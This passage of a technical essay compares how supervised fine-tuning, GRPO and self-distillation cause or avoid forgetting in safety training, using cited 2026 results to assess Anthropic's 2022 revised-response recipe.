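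Borrowed answers caused the most damage. Training Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge task with answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised its score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5. Training with GRPO raised the target score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

Chen and colleagues found that training on self-written answers still caused substantial forgetting when they collected the answers only once, from the initial model. For about the same gain on the target task, a model trained this way lost far more on other tasks than one trained with GRPO. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass over the data removed most of the forgetting. The researchers conclude that the protection comes from training on what the model currently writes. The KL penalty contributed little, since GRPO without it caused about as little forgetting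 in nearly every case. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's 2022 runs, where the penalty was negligible.

One proposed explanation for why supervised training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning is the direction of the KL divergence each minimizes. Supervised training minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target and $\pi$ is the policy, so the policy must cover every answer in the data, even if this takes probability away from old skills. Reinforcement learning minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which mainly discourages answers that the target makes unlikely. In a simulation that represented an old skill and a new one as separate bell curves, supervised training lost 12% of the old skill while learning the new one, and reinforcement learning lost almost none. When a single curve represented both skills, reinforcement learning forgot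 slightly more than supervised training, so its advantage depends on the model being able to represent the skills separately.

ThinkSafe also used a fixed set of answers, yet the model lost little reasoning ability. The training data included the model's usual answers to harmless prompts, which may have reinforced skills it already had. ThinkSafe also trained only a small set of added weights, at a tenth of Chen and colleagues' default learning rate. In their experiments, a lower rate reduced forgetting but also limited what the model learned.

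Another reason for the damage may be that supervised training treats all tokens alike. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a small model with a copy of itself that had a safety instruction in its prompt. On harmful requests, the two differed most over the first ten tokens of the answer, where the model commits to helping or declining, and much less after about thirty. Fine-tuning trains equally on every token, and in a 200-token refusal, 95% of them come after the first ten. Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, proved a related result for a simplified model in which reasoning is a path through a graph. In that model, supervised training changes the weights at every step and can overwrite earlier learning, while training with hints changes them only at the essential steps.

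Fu and colleagues therefore used self-distillation, in which the instructed copy of the model scored each token of the model's new answers. With the same source of prompts, this balanced safety and reasoning better than training on either ThinkSafe's fixed answers or SafeChain's borrowed ones, and the gains were largest on small models. In the ThinkSafe experiments, a similar method took 37.2 hours and scored only 1.7 points higher on reasoning than training on the fixed answers, with nearly the same safety.

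### Two checks on the benefit of fresh answers

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison close to fine-tuning on revised responses. Qwen3-8B wrote programs and received feedback such as error messages. The main method was self-distillation, with the feedback in place of the safety instruction. For comparison, the researchers had the initial model write new answers given the feedback, then used the successful ones for ordinary fine-tuning.

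| Training | Programming | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Fixed answers written with feedback | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| Continual self-distillation | 48.8 | 42.4 |

Training on the fixed answers led to the most forgetting and improved programming much less than continual self-distillation did. But it led to only one point more forgetting than continual self-distillation, and more than half of that difference comes from creative writing, one of the four tests. The model trained on fixed answers kept slightly more of its ability to follow precise formatting instructions than the other two models did.

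Training a model on its own fresh answers doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math, science, tool use and programming in turn, using either GRPO or the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues. The model learned math faster with self-distillation, reaching 56.4% on competition problems against 44.7% with GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model's math score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, below the original model's 48.9%. The GRPO-trained model ended above the original in every category.

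These self-distillation scores come from runs in which the teacher, the copy of the model that sees the extra information, was frozen. When the teacher's weights were instead updated quickly to follow the student's, performance fell to near zero by the third task. The student learned the teacher's quirks, the updates passed them back to the teacher, and each round made them stronger.

Wang and colleagues also proved that extra information in the teacher's prompt can move a model further than necessary. For any success rate, the policy with the least KL divergence from the original model changes only how often answers succeed. A teacher that has seen a solution or a critique also favors particular phrasings and lines of argument, even when others would succeed equally often. This preference adds further divergence, similar to the distortion from ThinkSafe's refusal instruction.

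### Revised responses as self-written data

The 2022 recipe departs from these ideal conditions in three ways. The model being trained is not the one that wrote the answers, the model that wrote them was given a critique, and the answers stay fixed during training.

The argument that self-written data changes the learner as little as possible is weaker when the learner is not the model that wrote the data. The lemma defines closeness relative to the learner, but a helpful-only model wrote Anthropic's data. This affects the plain helpful answers as well as the revisions. In ThinkSafe, the answers to harmless prompts are exactly at the optimum because the learner wrote them, while the corresponding answers in Anthropic's data came from another model.

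That may not have been much of a loss, because those answers had to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, and staying close to how it already answered would have defeated the purpose. The pre-trained model's knowledge and reasoning were still worth protecting, but Bai and colleagues' comparisons of SL-CAI measured only helpfulness and harmlessness. Staying close to a model's existing answers matters more when a developer fine-tunes a finished assistant. The course project's one-point loss on MT-Bench suggests that even then, using answers from the same kind of model is not enough to prevent a decline.

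ThinkSafe also relies on some safety knowledge from the learner's earlier training, which Lee and colleagues warn a base model may lack. Anthropic's plain pre-trained models probably had part of that knowledge, since they could at least pick out the more harmful of two answers.

Even when a model revises its own drafts, training on the revisions may change it more than minimally, because the critique favors some safe answers over others. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case, in which Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, learned from a copy of itself that had a safety constitution in its prompt. The training made the model safer, but its answers became short and formulaic, and a judge found them more helpful than the original model's in only 25% of comparisons. Training with GRPO instead made the model almost as safe and kept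 that figure at about 50%.

Revised responses are probably less prone to this. Wen and colleagues used a loss that penalizes the student for any token to which the teacher assigns low probability, which narrows the student's answers further. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains a model to cover all the answers in its data. The 2022 revisions were also rarely evasive.

The revisions' lack of variety is a more likely problem, because the model writes them with both its draft and the critique in context. Hübotter and colleagues found that when their teacher was given the failed attempt, its new program produced the same result as the old one 30% of the time, compared with 10% when it wasn't. The student trained with the failed attempt included also had lower entropy (0.23 versus 0.38) and solved fewer problems. The four similar revisions in the grocery-theft example fit this pattern. If such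 similarity is common, the critique loop also makes the supervised stage less useful for reinforcement learning.

How well the critique fits the prompt matters too. Fu and colleagues tried safety instructions that made between 9% and 78% of a model's unsafe answers safe. The more answers an instruction corrected, the safer the trained model became. Irrelevant principles would presumably be among the least effective.

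Fixing the answers in advance weakens the protection against forgetting. As training changes the model, even answers it wrote itself become off-policy. Anthropic made only one pass over its data, and about a quarter of the examples were ordinary requests, which should both limit the damage. An advantage of fixed answers is that the model that writes them can't pick up the learner's mistakes and pass them back in new answers, as the fast-moving teacher did in *Denser ≠ Better*. Chen and colleagues' remedy is a compromise between fixed and continually updated answers. A developer could pause training now and then, have the current model write and revise a new batch of answers, and continue with those.
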